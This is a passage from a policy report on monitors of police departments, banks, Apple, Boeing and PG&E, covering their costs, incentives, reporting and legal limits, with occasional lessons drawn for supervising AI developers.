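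The form of the order may also have mattered. A department that meets each of 51 independent tasks 95% of the time would meet all 51 at once only about 7% of the time. Real tasks are not independent, and judges can stop active monitoring of completed tasks, but a long list with no allowance for small lapses can keep a fairly good department under supervision indefinitely.

In May 2026 Warshaw reported that Oakland had met all 51 tasks for the first time. By September the department had again missed the 180-day target for serious misconduct cases. Some civil rights groups asked Orrick to wait at least another year, but the plaintiffs' lawyers did not oppose release, and he ended the case on September 29. "The season for judicial oversight is over," he said, according to KQED's *‘A New Beginning’* (2026). The decision seems sensible, since one missed deadline is weak evidence that a department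 has returned to brutality. It also made the end of supervision depend on a judge's overall impression, after 23 years of detailed scoring.

### Did policing in Los Angeles improve?

*Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree* (Stone, Foglesong and Cole, 2009) is one of the most thorough studies of any police department under supervision. The three Harvard researchers spent hundreds of hours observing police work, from patrols to the command staff, and analysed the department's data on crime, stops, arrests, complaints and use of force. They also held interviews and focus groups, collected a decade of earlier surveys, and ran three new surveys of residents, officers and people the police had recently arrested.

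The study found that 83% of residents rated the department's work as good or excellent. The use of serious force had fallen every year since 2004. Some officers complained that the decree discouraged them from doing their jobs, but pedestrian and vehicle stops had each doubled since 2002. A larger share of stops led to an arrest, and a larger share of arrests led to felony charges. More than two-thirds of Black and Hispanic residents approved of the department, though one in ten Black residents said that almost none of the officers they met treated them and their friends and families with respect.

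It is harder to say what caused the improvement. The study looked at one city, Bratton arrived a year after the decree began, and serious crime was falling. NBC Los Angeles' *Study LAPD Capable of Improving* noted that Bratton also hoped to use the report to persuade Feess to end the decree. The department therefore had a strong interest in the findings, though that does not make them wrong.

The starting year also matters because, as Prendergast (2021) points out in *Drive and Wave*, 2002 was a low point for police activity in Los Angeles. The department began investigating every complaint against an officer in 1998, three years before the decree. Officers responded by driving past trouble and waving, and arrests per recorded crime fell 40% by 2002. In November 2002 the monitor recommended changes to the complaints procedure because of a backlog. Five days later the department let commanding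 officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. Far fewer complaints led to discipline after that, and arrests returned to their 1998 level by 2006.

Prendergast compared the city's police with the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which polices nearby areas and some that the city surrounds. The sheriff's department's arrest rate hardly changed over the same period, so a general change in crime or in attitudes to the police is unlikely to explain the slump in the city. The doubling of stops since 2002 therefore looks partly like a recovery from that slump. Prendergast also found that use of force per crime was 35% higher in 2003 to 2006 than in 2001 and 2002. This does not contradict the Harvard team's finding that force fell, which covers only serious force and starts in 2004. A rate per crime can also rise when crime falls, even if force does not increase.

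The monitor's advice about the backlog was administratively reasonable, but according to Prendergast's evidence, it made officers less accountable to the public during a decree meant to make them more accountable. Nobody publicised the change, and an outsider who judged the department by its progress through the decree would have missed it, because the decree did not alter the complaints procedure.

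### Evidence from other cities

Researchers have also compared many departments, which helps to separate the effect of supervision from the effect of one good chief. In *Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation* (2017), Powell, Meitl and Worrall used data from 23 places that had come under federal agreements and estimated that federal civil rights suits fell by 23% to 36%. Lawsuits are a rough measure of misconduct, though, because they also depend on whether victims can find lawyers. The Justice Department also tends to step in when a police force is at its worst, so some improvement would probably have followed anyway.

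In *Going Local* (2020), Goh compared police killings under different kinds of federal intervention. Agreements with a court-appointed monitor were associated with about 29% fewer killings, but investigations alone showed no similar reduction. This is the best evidence that the monitor has an effect beyond the embarrassment of being investigated. However, killings are rare in any one city, relatively few cities have had monitors, and the government did not choose those cities at random.

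In *Policing the Police* (2020), Devi and Fryer found that crime usually fell after the Justice Department or a state opened an investigation of a police department. But in five places where the investigation followed a notorious killing or beating, including Baltimore and Chicago, they estimated almost 900 extra homicides and about 34,000 extra felonies over two years. The likely reason was that officers did less policing. In Chicago, police contacts with civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation was announced. Prendergast warns that scandals may also make people less willing to call the police or help them, and with only five places it is difficult to tell these effects apart. The study is about investigations, so it does not show that consent decrees raise crime.

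Few researchers have followed police departments after their release from a consent decree. One study that did, Chanin's *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (2015), found that some gains lasted and others faded. A monitor's final report is a weak guide to what happens after release, because it describes a department that still expects the monitor to visit.

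### Monitors who earn more by staying

A monitor's fees usually continue until the department complies, and the monitor's reports heavily influence when that happens. Police chiefs complain that this gives the monitor a reason never to be satisfied. They raise this more often than the usual fear about capture, which is that a monitor will go easy on the organisation that pays it. "Where is the incentive to find you in compliance?" asked Anne Kirkpatrick, a former Oakland chief, about what she called a million-dollar-a-year contract. Police Magazine's *Who Monitors the Consent Decree Monitors* (2021) quoted her and proposed replacing monitors with salaried government lawyers.

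Warshaw's work in Oakland overlapped with his monitorship of the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona. Few people have the experience to do the job, and a monitor who has seen several departments can compare them. But repeated appointments can turn monitoring into a career, and a monitor with two cases has less time for each.

The Los Angeles and Oakland cases give only limited support to the idea that monitors' fees drive the delays. In Los Angeles, the judge extended the decree further than the monitor had asked. In Oakland, Warshaw's report of the missed target in September 2026 could have prolonged the case, but the department's own chief accepted that it had slipped. Monitors still have a financial incentive to prolong cases, and a judge who relies mainly on the monitor for evidence cannot easily tell a careful monitor from a slow one.

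### The disputed bill in Maricopa County

The Maricopa case, *Melendres*, is a class action that Latino drivers brought in 2007 against Sheriff Joe Arpaio. After a trial, Judge Murray Snow found in 2013 that the sheriff's office had racially profiled Latinos, and he issued a structural injunction. Snow imposed this order on an unwilling defendant, whereas Los Angeles and Oakland agreed to theirs. He later found Arpaio in civil contempt, and in 2022 he found a later sheriff, Paul Penzone, in civil contempt as well. After each finding, Snow added new duties and gave the monitor more power. The four main orders now run to 368 paragraphs.

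County officials argue that all this costs too much. By August 2025 they put the total at $353 million, including money budgeted for the following year. Snow ordered a review of the sheriff's spending in 2024, and the US District Court for the District of Arizona's *Order* (2025) published the result. Two budget analysts examined $226 million that the sheriff's office had charged to the case since 2014 and concluded that $163 million of it, or 72%, should not have been charged to the case or had not been properly divided between court-ordered and ordinary work.

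The largest item was more than $57 million for patrol supervisors. The analysts found that patrol districts already had enough supervisors to satisfy the court. The office had also charged a golf cart, cable television and 42 vehicles to the case. ProPublica and the news site Arizona Luminaria reported that it had bought 950 body cameras when at most 513 employees needed one.

The county had a possible motive to label spending this way. Arizona's constitution limits what counties can spend, but the cost of complying with an involuntary federal judgment can be exempt. The analysts calculated that, without the wrongly labelled costs, the county would have exceeded its limit by at least $13 million in the 2022 fiscal year. So a defendant can have its own reasons to let the cost of supervision grow, apart from the monitor's fees.

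The 72% figure presumably includes some real costs of the court's orders. About $51 million of the $163 million was spending that the office should have divided, such as the pay of staff who spent part of their time on court-ordered work. The analysts were also not independent of the monitor, who chose them and directed their work, and whose supervision the county was attacking. They did not examine legal costs or the monitor's own fees, which Sheriff Jerry Sheridan put at $32 million over 11 years in an interview for FOX 10 Phoenix's *$160M spending claims complicate MCSO’s push to end federal oversight*.

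Snow planned to appoint a special master to settle any serious disagreement about the findings. The county and the sheriff asked to challenge them, then dropped the challenge, calling the expense unnecessary. Two county supervisors added that the county's accounts were not the federal court's concern. The public still has no figure that both sides accept. A court could avoid much of this trouble by setting the accounting rules in its first order instead of eleven years later.

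In 2026 the county asked Snow to end the supervision altogether. Sheridan supported the request, although a judge had found that he undermined the reforms as Arpaio's second-in-command (Carranza and Rieser, 2026, *This Sheriff Says His Department Eliminated Racial Bias. Data Shows Otherwise*). By then the sheriff's office was more than 90% compliant with the two major orders. The two main remaining problems were racial disparities in traffic stops and a backlog of 433 misconduct investigations as of that spring.

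Snow refused in September. The county relied on studies that found very small differences between how long deputies detained Hispanic and white drivers. But those studies left out stops that ran long for reasons such as suspected drunk driving or a language barrier, and these made up at least half of all stops in 2024 and 2025. The plaintiffs' expert used every stop from 2023 and 2024 and found a gap of 4.7 minutes, according to ABC News' *Judge rejects bid to release Arizona sheriff’s office from supervision* (2026). There can be good reasons to exclude unusual stops, but when they make up half the total, excluding them determines the result. An AI developer that could choose which test results to count could influence its findings in the same way. The plaintiffs could expose the problem only because they had the full data and could pay an expert to analyse it.

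Maricopa County filed its appeal in October, as Buchanan (2026) reported in *Maricopa County will ask appeals court to end sheriff's office oversight*. Meanwhile, the two sides are negotiating over which parts of the orders they can drop.

### The Justice Department's rules for monitors

Complaints like Kirkpatrick's led the Justice Department to review how it used monitors. Officials held more than 50 sessions with monitors, police chiefs, city officials, campaigners and academics. Most participants thought decrees had been the main cause of change in the agencies under them, but wanted the monitoring to be cheaper and more consistent. The department set out the resulting policy in a memorandum, *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021).

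Under the policy, each new decree should cap the monitor's annual fees, and the judge could be allowed to adjust the cap as the police department makes progress. The memorandum also encourages flat fees, reduced rates and the use of universities and non-profit organisations. A lead monitor may serve only one place at a time. After two or three years, the judge should ask the parties and the public how the monitor has performed before renewing the appointment. Monitors should publish their bills and methods, and the Justice Department would develop standard assessment tools so that cities face equally demanding tests. At a hearing within five years, the city could argue for release or, failing that, a plan for completing the decree would be set, according to the US Department of Justice's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Announces Results of Monitor Review*.

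These measures address the complaints directly, but some have drawbacks. A fixed fee removes the reward for delay but rewards doing less work each month. Reappointment makes a monitor answerable for poor performance, but it also gives the police department a say in whether the monitor keeps the job. That could bring back the more familiar kind of capture, in which the monitor goes easy on the department. Standard assessment tools have fewer drawbacks because they make assessments depend less on one person's judgment.

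The rules also did not cover the cases that had drawn the most complaints, because they apply only to future decrees in the Justice Department's own cases. Oakland's agreement was with private plaintiffs, and Maricopa's orders were already years old, so Warshaw could keep both jobs. Representative Andy Biggs of Arizona has since proposed a law that would limit the pay and terms of court-appointed monitors.

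### When the plaintiff changes its mind

The 2021 policy depended on the Justice Department continuing to seek decrees. Attorney General Jeff Sessions had made this much harder in November 2018 with a memorandum on agreements with state and local governments. It required approval by senior political appointees and more evidence before the department could seek a decree, and it called for a fixed end date. Attorney General Merrick Garland withdrew those limits in April 2021.

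Garland's Justice Department then investigated the police in Minneapolis, where an officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, and in Louisville, where officers shot Breonna Taylor the same year. It signed proposed decrees with Louisville in December 2024 and with Minneapolis in January 2025. Neither decree had a judge's approval when the second Trump administration took office, and in May 2025 the department asked the courts to dismiss both cases. The Minneapolis judge did so within a week, and the Louisville decree never took effect.

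Each investigation had taken around two years, and the cities had then spent many months negotiating. The outcome depended on whether anyone else could enforce a similar agreement. Minneapolis had already settled with Minnesota's human rights department in 2023, and a state court can enforce that settlement, so outside supervision of its police continued. Louisville had no second plaintiff. It announced its own reform plan with an outside monitor, but no judge can punish the city for abandoning the plan.

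A decree is safer once a judge has entered it. In 2017, after an earlier change of administration, the Justice Department asked for more time to reconsider its agreement with Baltimore. The city still wanted the agreement, and the judge entered it anyway. In Maricopa, the Justice Department had often sided with the plaintiffs, but in 2026 it supported the county's request for release. The private plaintiffs opposed the request, and Judge Snow kept the orders in place.

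The 1994 law lets only the Justice Department sue. Private plaintiffs must rely on older civil rights law, under which it is difficult to get an injunction against a whole police department. In the leading case, *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), officers had choked a motorist, Adolph Lyons, until he lost consciousness. He could seek money for his injuries, but the Supreme Court ruled that he could not seek an order against the use of chokeholds because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again.

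## Monitors inside companies at HSBC, Apple and Boeing

In 2013 Michael Cherkasky, who had monitored the Los Angeles police, became the monitor at HSBC, a much larger organisation with branches in more than 60 countries. The bank had admitted to failures that let drug traffickers launder money, and it had to hire a monitor as part of a deal to avoid prosecution. Cherkasky had reported in Los Angeles to a judge who had the power to extend the supervision and used it, but at HSBC he reported to prosecutors. When a judge tried to oversee the HSBC monitorship as well, an appeals court ruled that the judge could not.

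Many monitors inside American companies report to prosecutors. A judge can also impose a monitor on a company after a trial, as Denise Cote did with Apple in 2013. Boeing, which faced a fraud charge after two crashes that killed 346 people, has had neither kind of monitor.

### How a company gets a monitor

Prosecutors can require a monitor in a deferred prosecution agreement. They can also require one in a non-prosecution agreement, in which they promise not to pursue charges at all if the company keeps to the terms. The company usually admits the facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms. It then typically proposes three candidates for monitor, and the prosecutors choose one, according to BuzzFeed News, which investigated HSBC's monitorship. The company pays the monitor. The agreement sets out what the monitor should review, but the monitor cannot compel anyone to hand over documents or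 answer questions. If the company withholds something, the monitor can only tell the prosecutors.

A monitor under a court order has more support, because the judge can settle disputes and punish obstruction as contempt. The public may also be able to read the monitor's reports, because the judge uses them to decide whether to enforce or end the order.

Prosecutors' freedom to choose monitors caused a scandal in 2007. The US attorney for New Jersey, Chris Christie, had settled an investigation into payments to surgeons by makers of artificial hips and knees. One of the companies, Zimmer, had to hire John Ashcroft, a former US attorney general and Christie's former boss, as its monitor. Members of Congress objected to the large fees and the lack of competition for the work. In March 2008 the Justice Department issued rules requiring prosecutors to check for conflicts of interest, consider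 candidates through a committee so that nobody could choose a monitor alone, and get approval from the deputy attorney general, the department's second-ranking official.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in its testimony *Corporate Crime* (2009) that prosecutors had followed the rules, but that the Justice Department should explain more clearly what it would do when a company and its monitor disagreed. The department issued guidance on such disputes in 2010. Later, the Justice Department (2023) set out a public process for selecting monitors in all US attorneys' offices.

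These rules mainly guard against favouritism by prosecutors. They do less to limit the company's influence, which is considerable if it draws up the list of candidates and pays the monitor.

### HSBC's five years

HSBC signed its agreement in December 2012. Its American bank had failed to maintain proper controls against money laundering, and about $881 million in drug money had passed through it. HSBC had also handled payments for customers under US sanctions. It admitted the facts in a 30-page statement and paid about $1.9 billion. Prosecutors would drop the charges after five years if they decided, "in [their] sole discretion", that the bank had kept its promises.

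Cherkasky's team visited many of HSBC's offices abroad, where it interviewed staff and examined data and policies. BuzzFeed News reported that some of these visits ran into problems. HSBC told the team it could not look through customers' accounts in Switzerland, so the team asked the British regulator to intervene. In Sri Lanka, the team had to promise not to look at politicians' accounts, but the government still did not respond to its visa requests. In Hong Kong, employees often became unavailable just before their interviews. Much of this account comes from unnamed people who knew the monitor's work, and some of them may have wanted to blame the bank. But it is consistent with the monitor's limited powers, since he depended on HSBC's cooperation and had very little influence over foreign governments.

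The monitor still learned enough to criticize the bank, and his reports repeatedly mentioned weaknesses in the software meant to catch suspicious payments. In March 2017 the Justice Department told the court that the bank's problems were "systemic". Late that year the monitor's team sent the department a long letter about the bank's errors over five years. Two people familiar with the letter told BuzzFeed News they had thought it might lead prosecutors to bring charges or extend the monitoring.

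HSBC's *Expiration of 2012 Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2017) announced on December 11 that the bank had "lived up to all of its commitments" and that the Justice Department would ask the court to dismiss the charges. Two months later, HSBC told its shareholders that the monitor, Michael Cherkasky, had noted "significant progress" in his final report. He had also found possible instances of financial crime and some areas where the bank was "not yet adequately managing financial crime risk". The Asian Banker reported that Cherkasky would stay until July 2018, but by then the bank no longer faced the charges.

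Both statements could be true, because the agreement required dozens of specific measures and a bank can carry them all out while its controls remain weak. That is a serious flaw in an agreement meant to stop money laundering.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much HSBC improved. By 2017 about 5,000 of its employees worked on financial crime, up from a few hundred when it signed the agreement, and the bank describes itself as much safer. *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, examines 73 leaked reports that HSBC had sent to the US Treasury about suspicious transactions. Some concerned 16 shell companies that had moved nearly $1.5 billion through Hong Kong. HSBC's American staff could not establish basic facts about these companies, such as who owned them. The bank also reported a suspected pyramid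 scheme to the Treasury at least three times, but its Hong Kong branch let the scheme's operators withdraw more than $7 million in the week after a US regulator obtained an order to freeze the money.

Banks must report suspicious activity, and HSBC files tens of thousands of reports a year, so 73 leaked ones cannot show how common such failures were. But one of HSBC's main promises was to fix how its branches shared information, and the Hong Kong cases suggest that it was slow to do so.

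The prosecutors' threat may not have frightened the bank much. HSBC employed thousands of people in Buffalo, New York, and two people told BuzzFeed News that compliance officials joked about what might happen to the city if the authorities punished the bank. Prosecutors might be just as reluctant to bring charges that could ruin an AI developer if hospitals, banks or the government relied on its models.

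### Who may read a monitor's reports

HSBC's agreement came before a judge only because of the Speedy Trial Act. The Act normally requires a criminal trial to start within 70 days, so prosecutors who want to postpone charges for five years need a judge to suspend that deadline. Judge John Gleeson did so in July 2013, but he also claimed the power to supervise the agreement and ordered quarterly progress reports. He reasoned that the court was not "a potted plant" and that the parties had involved it by filing a criminal case.

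In April 2015, the government told Gleeson that the monitor thought HSBC was acting in good faith but sometimes moving too slowly, and that senior managers in one part of the bank had not cooperated properly with internal reviews. Gleeson asked for the monitor's full report, which had more than 250 pages and six long appendices. That November, Hubert Moore, a homeowner in a dispute with HSBC over his mortgage, wrote to the court asking for it too.

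Gleeson (2016), in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A*, decided to publish a redacted version of the monitor's report. He thought he would need the report at the end of the five years, when the government would need his permission to dismiss the charges. If it showed that HSBC was still laundering drug money on a large scale, he wrote, it would "demean this institution" for him to sit by quietly. HSBC and the government argued that publication would discourage employees from talking to the monitor and show criminals where the bank's defences were weak. Gleeson answered that he could remove names and sensitive details. He also found much of the report too general to help a money launderer. Hong Kong's banking regulator had described it as largely historical, since HSBC had fixed or was fixing many of the problems.

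The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, reversed the decision in *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017). It held that the Constitution leaves decisions about prosecution to the executive branch, and that judges must presume that prosecutors act properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. A judge has no "roving commission" to watch them for misconduct. The Speedy Trial Act lets the judge check only that the agreement is genuine and not a trick to avoid the Act's time limit. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., had reached the same conclusion a year earlier.

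The Second Circuit accepted that a judge might step in on evidence of real impropriety, for example after a letter from a whistleblower, but not just because the company was reforming slowly. A monitor's report is one of the most likely places for such evidence to appear, yet a judge who may not ask for the report must rely on someone leaking it. Judge Rosemary Pooler agreed that existing law required the result, but suggested that Congress consider giving judges a role in reviewing these agreements.

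A consent decree would have given the public a better claim. In an earlier case, the Second Circuit had allowed the public to read compliance reports on two jails in Erie County, New York. The settlement required the consultants to file their reports with the court, and the judge had the power to reopen the case. But a civil decree does not guarantee publication. In a case about the insurer AIG, the appeals court in Washington refused access to an independent consultant's reports because the trial judge had not relied on them. An order meant to let the public see a monitor's reports on an AI developer should therefore require the monitor to file them with the court and give the judge a reason to use them.

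### Apple's quarrel with its monitor

In July 2013 Judge Cote found after a trial that Apple had helped five of the six largest American publishers conspire to raise the price of e-books. Apple denied this and appealed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2014), the plaintiffs, who included the Justice Department and 31 states, first proposed a monitor to check Apple's compliance with the whole judgment for ten years. Cote ordered a much narrower role, in which the monitor would review Apple's antitrust policies and training for two years, a term she could extend.

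The plaintiffs nominated the candidates for Apple's monitor. Apple could object but could not suggest anyone without the plaintiffs' agreement. The plaintiffs also approved the monitor's fees, which Apple had to pay. In October 2013 Judge Cote appointed their nominee, the lawyer Michael Bromwich, under Rule 53.

Apple and Bromwich were soon arguing. The order required him to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, so Apple expected him to wait. Bromwich had understood from private conversations with Cote that she wanted a fast start, and within six days he asked to interview members of the board. When Apple's lawyers resisted, he wrote directly to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and the directors, and urged them to deal with his team without outside lawyers. His earlier monitorships had all come from settlements, and none of those organisations had dealt with him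 through outside lawyers.

Apple also objected to the cost. Bromwich proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15% administrative fee. He was not an antitrust expert, so he wanted to bring in a lawyer who was, at $1,025 an hour. His bill for the first two weeks came to $138,432. Court-supervised mediation later brought his rate down to $1,000.

In December 2013 Apple asked Cote to suspend the injunction while it appealed. Bromwich wrote a declaration defending his work, and the plaintiffs filed it with their opposition to Apple's request. Apple then asked Cote to remove him for taking sides. She refused both requests. An appeals panel also declined to suspend the monitoring, but relied on the plaintiffs' assurance that Bromwich could assess Apple's compliance programmes and how Apple explained them to its staff, but could not investigate whether the staff obeyed antitrust law.

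In *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), the Second Circuit somewhat reluctantly left Bromwich in place. Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote for the court that filing the declaration through one side was "the opposite of best practice". He called the system under which the monitor negotiated his pay with Apple's opponents "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". But the court found that, on the limited record before it, Cote had acted within her discretion, and that any replacement would also have had an interest in getting paid.

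Judge Jesse Furman agreed, but put more of the blame on Apple. Cote's dispute procedure gave Apple ten days to raise an objection with the plaintiffs and allowed the company to go to her if they failed to settle it. Apple hardly used the procedure. It did not tell Cote that Bromwich had started too early until the 90 days were nearly over, and it took almost two months to raise the issue of his fees with her. When Cote heard about the problems, she quickly confirmed that employees could have a lawyer at interviews and dropped a plan for private monthly briefings with Bromwich.

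Furman's criticism seems fair, although a company might understandably hesitate to complain about a monitor to the judge who appointed him. An order against an unwilling AI developer would need a similar procedure, since the developer could otherwise delay access for months by arguing about it. Settling the fees, the start date and the role of lawyers before the monitor arrives would also help.

In October 2015 the Justice Department recommended ending the monitorship on schedule. It was unhappy with Apple's lack of cooperation but thought the company now had a sound programme of antitrust policies and training. Cote agreed. Apple left supervision after two years despite fighting its monitor throughout, while Los Angeles, which mostly cooperated, took 12. The main reason is probably that Apple's task was smaller, since a company can write policies and train its managers in two years. Because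 the task was narrow, nobody had tested whether Apple's executives behaved differently when they next negotiated with suppliers.

### Boeing and its consultant

Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States. They alleged that the company had deceived regulators about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, which investigators later linked to the plane's two crashes. The government postponed prosecution under a three-year agreement. It did not require an independent monitor because it considered that the misconduct had not been widespread and that senior managers had not taken part. Boeing agreed to report on its own progress.

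In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with prosecutors was due to end, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. That May, the government told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate anti-fraud programme. A monitor of Boeing's anti-fraud controls might not have noticed a badly fitted panel, but would have examined the programme from the start and would probably have warned prosecutors well before the agreement was due to end.

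In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, accept an independent monitor and serve probation, which a judge in another case had used to supervise the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor. He also objected to a provision about diversity in selecting the monitor and to the court's small role under the agreement.

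After a change of administration, the government offered Boeing easier terms. Under a non-prosecution agreement signed in May 2025, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the victims' families and safety measures, and would choose its own compliance consultant, Fortune (2025) reported. The government asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. In a passage quoted by The Texas Lawbook, he wrote that the government had argued that Boeing's failure to reform justified a guilty plea and an independent monitor, but now expected the company to fix its culture with "a consultant of its own choosing". He agreed with the families who opposed the deal that it did not secure enough accountability, but he dismissed the case in November 2025 because he concluded that he had no authority to refuse.

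O'Connor could therefore block the stricter agreement but not the weaker one. A judge can reject a plea agreement, because the court must pass sentence, but has very little power to keep a prosecution going once the government drops it. This gives companies and prosecutors a reason to choose deals that a judge cannot stop. O'Connor had good grounds for objecting to the veto, but the families ended up with no monitor.

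Some families petitioned the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, within a week, according to the Justice Department. Other families had supported the agreement. In March 2026 a panel of the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against the challengers. The judges said the law on crime victims' rights does not give them "an unlimited right" to appeal when the government drops a prosecution, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The challengers asked the full court to reconsider, and Boeing and the government opposed the request, Chiem (2026) reported in May in *Boeing, DOJ Say No Need For Full 5th Circ. Review Of NPA*.

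### The narrower policy of 2025

Boeing signed its agreement 17 days after the Justice Department's Criminal Division restricted the use of monitors. Under the new policy, prosecutors should impose one only when "necessary". According to *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, this means that prosecutors cannot expect the company to set up an effective compliance programme or cannot prevent the same misconduct from happening again without "such heavy-handed intervention". Galeotti, the head of the division, set out the details in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025), which limits monitors' fees and provides for regular meetings between the monitor, the company and prosecutors.

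Boeing seems to have met the policy's test for a monitor, since by the government's own account it had failed for three years to set up an effective compliance programme. The policy therefore does not fully explain the decision not to impose a monitor.

The division also reviewed all its existing monitorships. By the autumn it had ended some early and kept others, according to Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025). Some of these decisions may have been sensible, since a company that has already reformed gains little from paying a monitor for another year. But companies learned that they might escape a monitor by waiting for a friendlier administration. In 2018 the department told prosecutors to use monitors only where there was a clear need, and in 2021 it withdrew any suggestion that monitors should be rare. Its policy on corporate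 monitors has therefore been about as unstable as its policy on police decrees, and a monitor under a prosecutor's agreement cannot turn to a judge when the policy changes.

### Whether monitors work

Nobody has good figures on how often corporate monitors succeed. By the end of 2009 the Justice Department was keeping better track of its deferred and non-prosecution agreements, but GAO concluded that it still needed to evaluate whether they worked. In a rough count, BuzzFeed News later found that of 17 other financial institutions that had received deferred prosecution agreements since 2010 for failures like HSBC's, at least four had broken the law again and paid fines. HSBC entered a new agreement over fraud a month after its first one expired, and a third two years later. These figures are not encouraging, but they cannot show what difference the agreements made without a comparison with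 banks that prosecutors took to trial or left alone.

Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, has done much of the academic work on monitors. Her article *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* proposes a way to report the results of monitorships to the public, according to Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023). When a company announces that its monitor has left, outsiders currently cannot tell whether the company reformed or the monitor's term simply ended. This also makes it hard for judges and prosecutors to learn which monitors are effective.

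The main argument for secrecy is that employees will speak more freely if they know the monitor's report will stay private. *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports*, an earlier piece by Martinez (then writing as Root), weighs this against the argument that publication puts extra pressure on a company to improve. The worry about employees is reasonable, especially where only a few people understand the technical problems and colleagues could easily guess who had talked. But secrecy did not produce much openness at HSBC's foreign branches. Elise Bean, who led the US Senate's investigation of the bank, at first supported the fine and the monitor, but came to think that keeping the findings secret had ruined the arrangement. A short public statement of which duties the company had met and which problems remained would reveal much less than the full report, and need not identify anyone.

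Martinez (2026), in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, also wants judges and regulators to choose monitors for their expertise and to measure changes in behaviour. She suggests teams that combine lawyers with people who know the industry and how organisations work. The Apple case supports her on expertise, since the antitrust monitor lacked a background in antitrust law and the company had to pay for someone else who had one. An AI developer's monitor would similarly need engineers.

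Companies can count policies and training sessions much more easily than they can measure behaviour. At a bank, a monitor could take a random sample of accounts that staff had flagged as suspicious and record how many the bank investigated properly, and how quickly it closed those it should not have kept. Someone could repeat the check two years after the monitor left. These checks would have required little more access than Cherkasky was supposed to have, and would have given prosecutors, and eventually the public, a figure to compare with HSBC's claim that it had kept its promises.

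## A judge's supervision of Pacific Gas and Electric after its conviction

A judge has more power over a company on probation than over one with a deferred prosecution agreement. The judge sets the conditions at sentencing and can change them later, even if the company has not violated them. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies power to about 16 million people in California, was on probation from January 2017 to January 2022. For most of that time, Judge William Alsup supervised it with the help of a monitor. Like an AI developer, PG&E ran a complicated technology that few outsiders understood in detail and whose failures could kill many people at once.

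### The original gas-safety conditions

In 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and injuring 58. In 2016 a jury convicted the company of five violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the federal investigation. Judge Thelton Henderson, who also supervised California's prison medical care and Oakland's police, fined PG&E $3 million and put it on probation for five years. Both were the maximum he could impose, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (2020), which Judge William Alsup wrote after taking over the case. KQED's *Judge to PG&E* reported that Henderson also made the company advertise its convictions on television.

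The monitor, Mark Filip, began with 15 technical requirements for the gas system. His final report, from November 2021, is attached to Long and Ashford's *Prepared Testimony of Thomas Long and Sylvie Ashford* (2024), written for a consumer group. Some requirements were easy to measure. For example, PG&E had to pressure-test at least 500 miles of pipeline in two years, and it tested 540. Filip's team attended several of the tests, and engineers helped the team audit pressure records and recalculate how long sections of pipe would last.

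The monitor concluded that gas safety had improved substantially, and no pipeline explosion had killed or injured a customer since San Bruno. Such explosions are rare, so the tests are better evidence than the lack of casualties. PG&E had started some of the reforms before the monitor arrived. Even so, this part of the probation worked fairly well. The hazard was well understood, and federal investigators and the state regulator had already worked out most of the remedies that Henderson's requirements put into effect.

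### Fires and written questions

In October 2017, less than a year into the probation, 21 major wildfires burned through northern California's wine country. The state fire agency, Cal Fire, found that PG&E had started 17 of them, and those 17 fires killed 22 people. Everyone involved in the probation then agreed that the monitor should also look at the electricity network, but he did not begin most of this work until early 2019. By then the Camp Fire of November 2018 had destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. The supervision had focused on the previous disaster for too long. A court order that listed tests for an AI model's known dangers could similarly miss new ones.

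Later that November, Alsup asked PG&E in writing whether reckless operation of its power lines had started any wildfires, and whether that would breach the condition that it commit no more crimes. He also asked what the monitor had done about power lines, Courthouse News reported.

Alsup's questions became much more technical. The Camp Fire had started when a worn C-hook, a piece of metal that held up a high-voltage line, broke and let the line fall against its tower. In December 2019 Alsup asked how high the hook had been, why the tower had two sets of holes for hooks, and whether a drone had ever inspected it. He also told PG&E to respond to a news story's claim that the company had known about worn hooks since 1987.

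PG&E filed the 1987 test report in its *Response to Follow-Up Questions re CPUC Report on Camp Fire* (2019). In the tests, two worn hooks rated to hold 30,000 pounds had broken at 11,500. The company also acknowledged that before the fire it had not specifically tracked how long individual hooks had been in place.

Alsup's direct questions got these answers onto the public record within two weeks, much faster than an ordinary lawsuit would have. But he knew what to ask largely because the state regulator had investigated the fire and a journalist had found the old test.

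### The plan to prevent every fire

Alsup's *Order to Show Cause* (2019) that January contained his most ambitious proposal. Before the fire season began on June 21, PG&E would have to inspect its entire grid again and remove or trim every tree that could fall onto a line in high wind. Engineers would certify under oath how much wind each section could safely withstand. If the wind exceeded that level, PG&E would have to shut off the power, without considering its profits or the inconvenience to customers. The aim was for PG&E to cause no fires that season.

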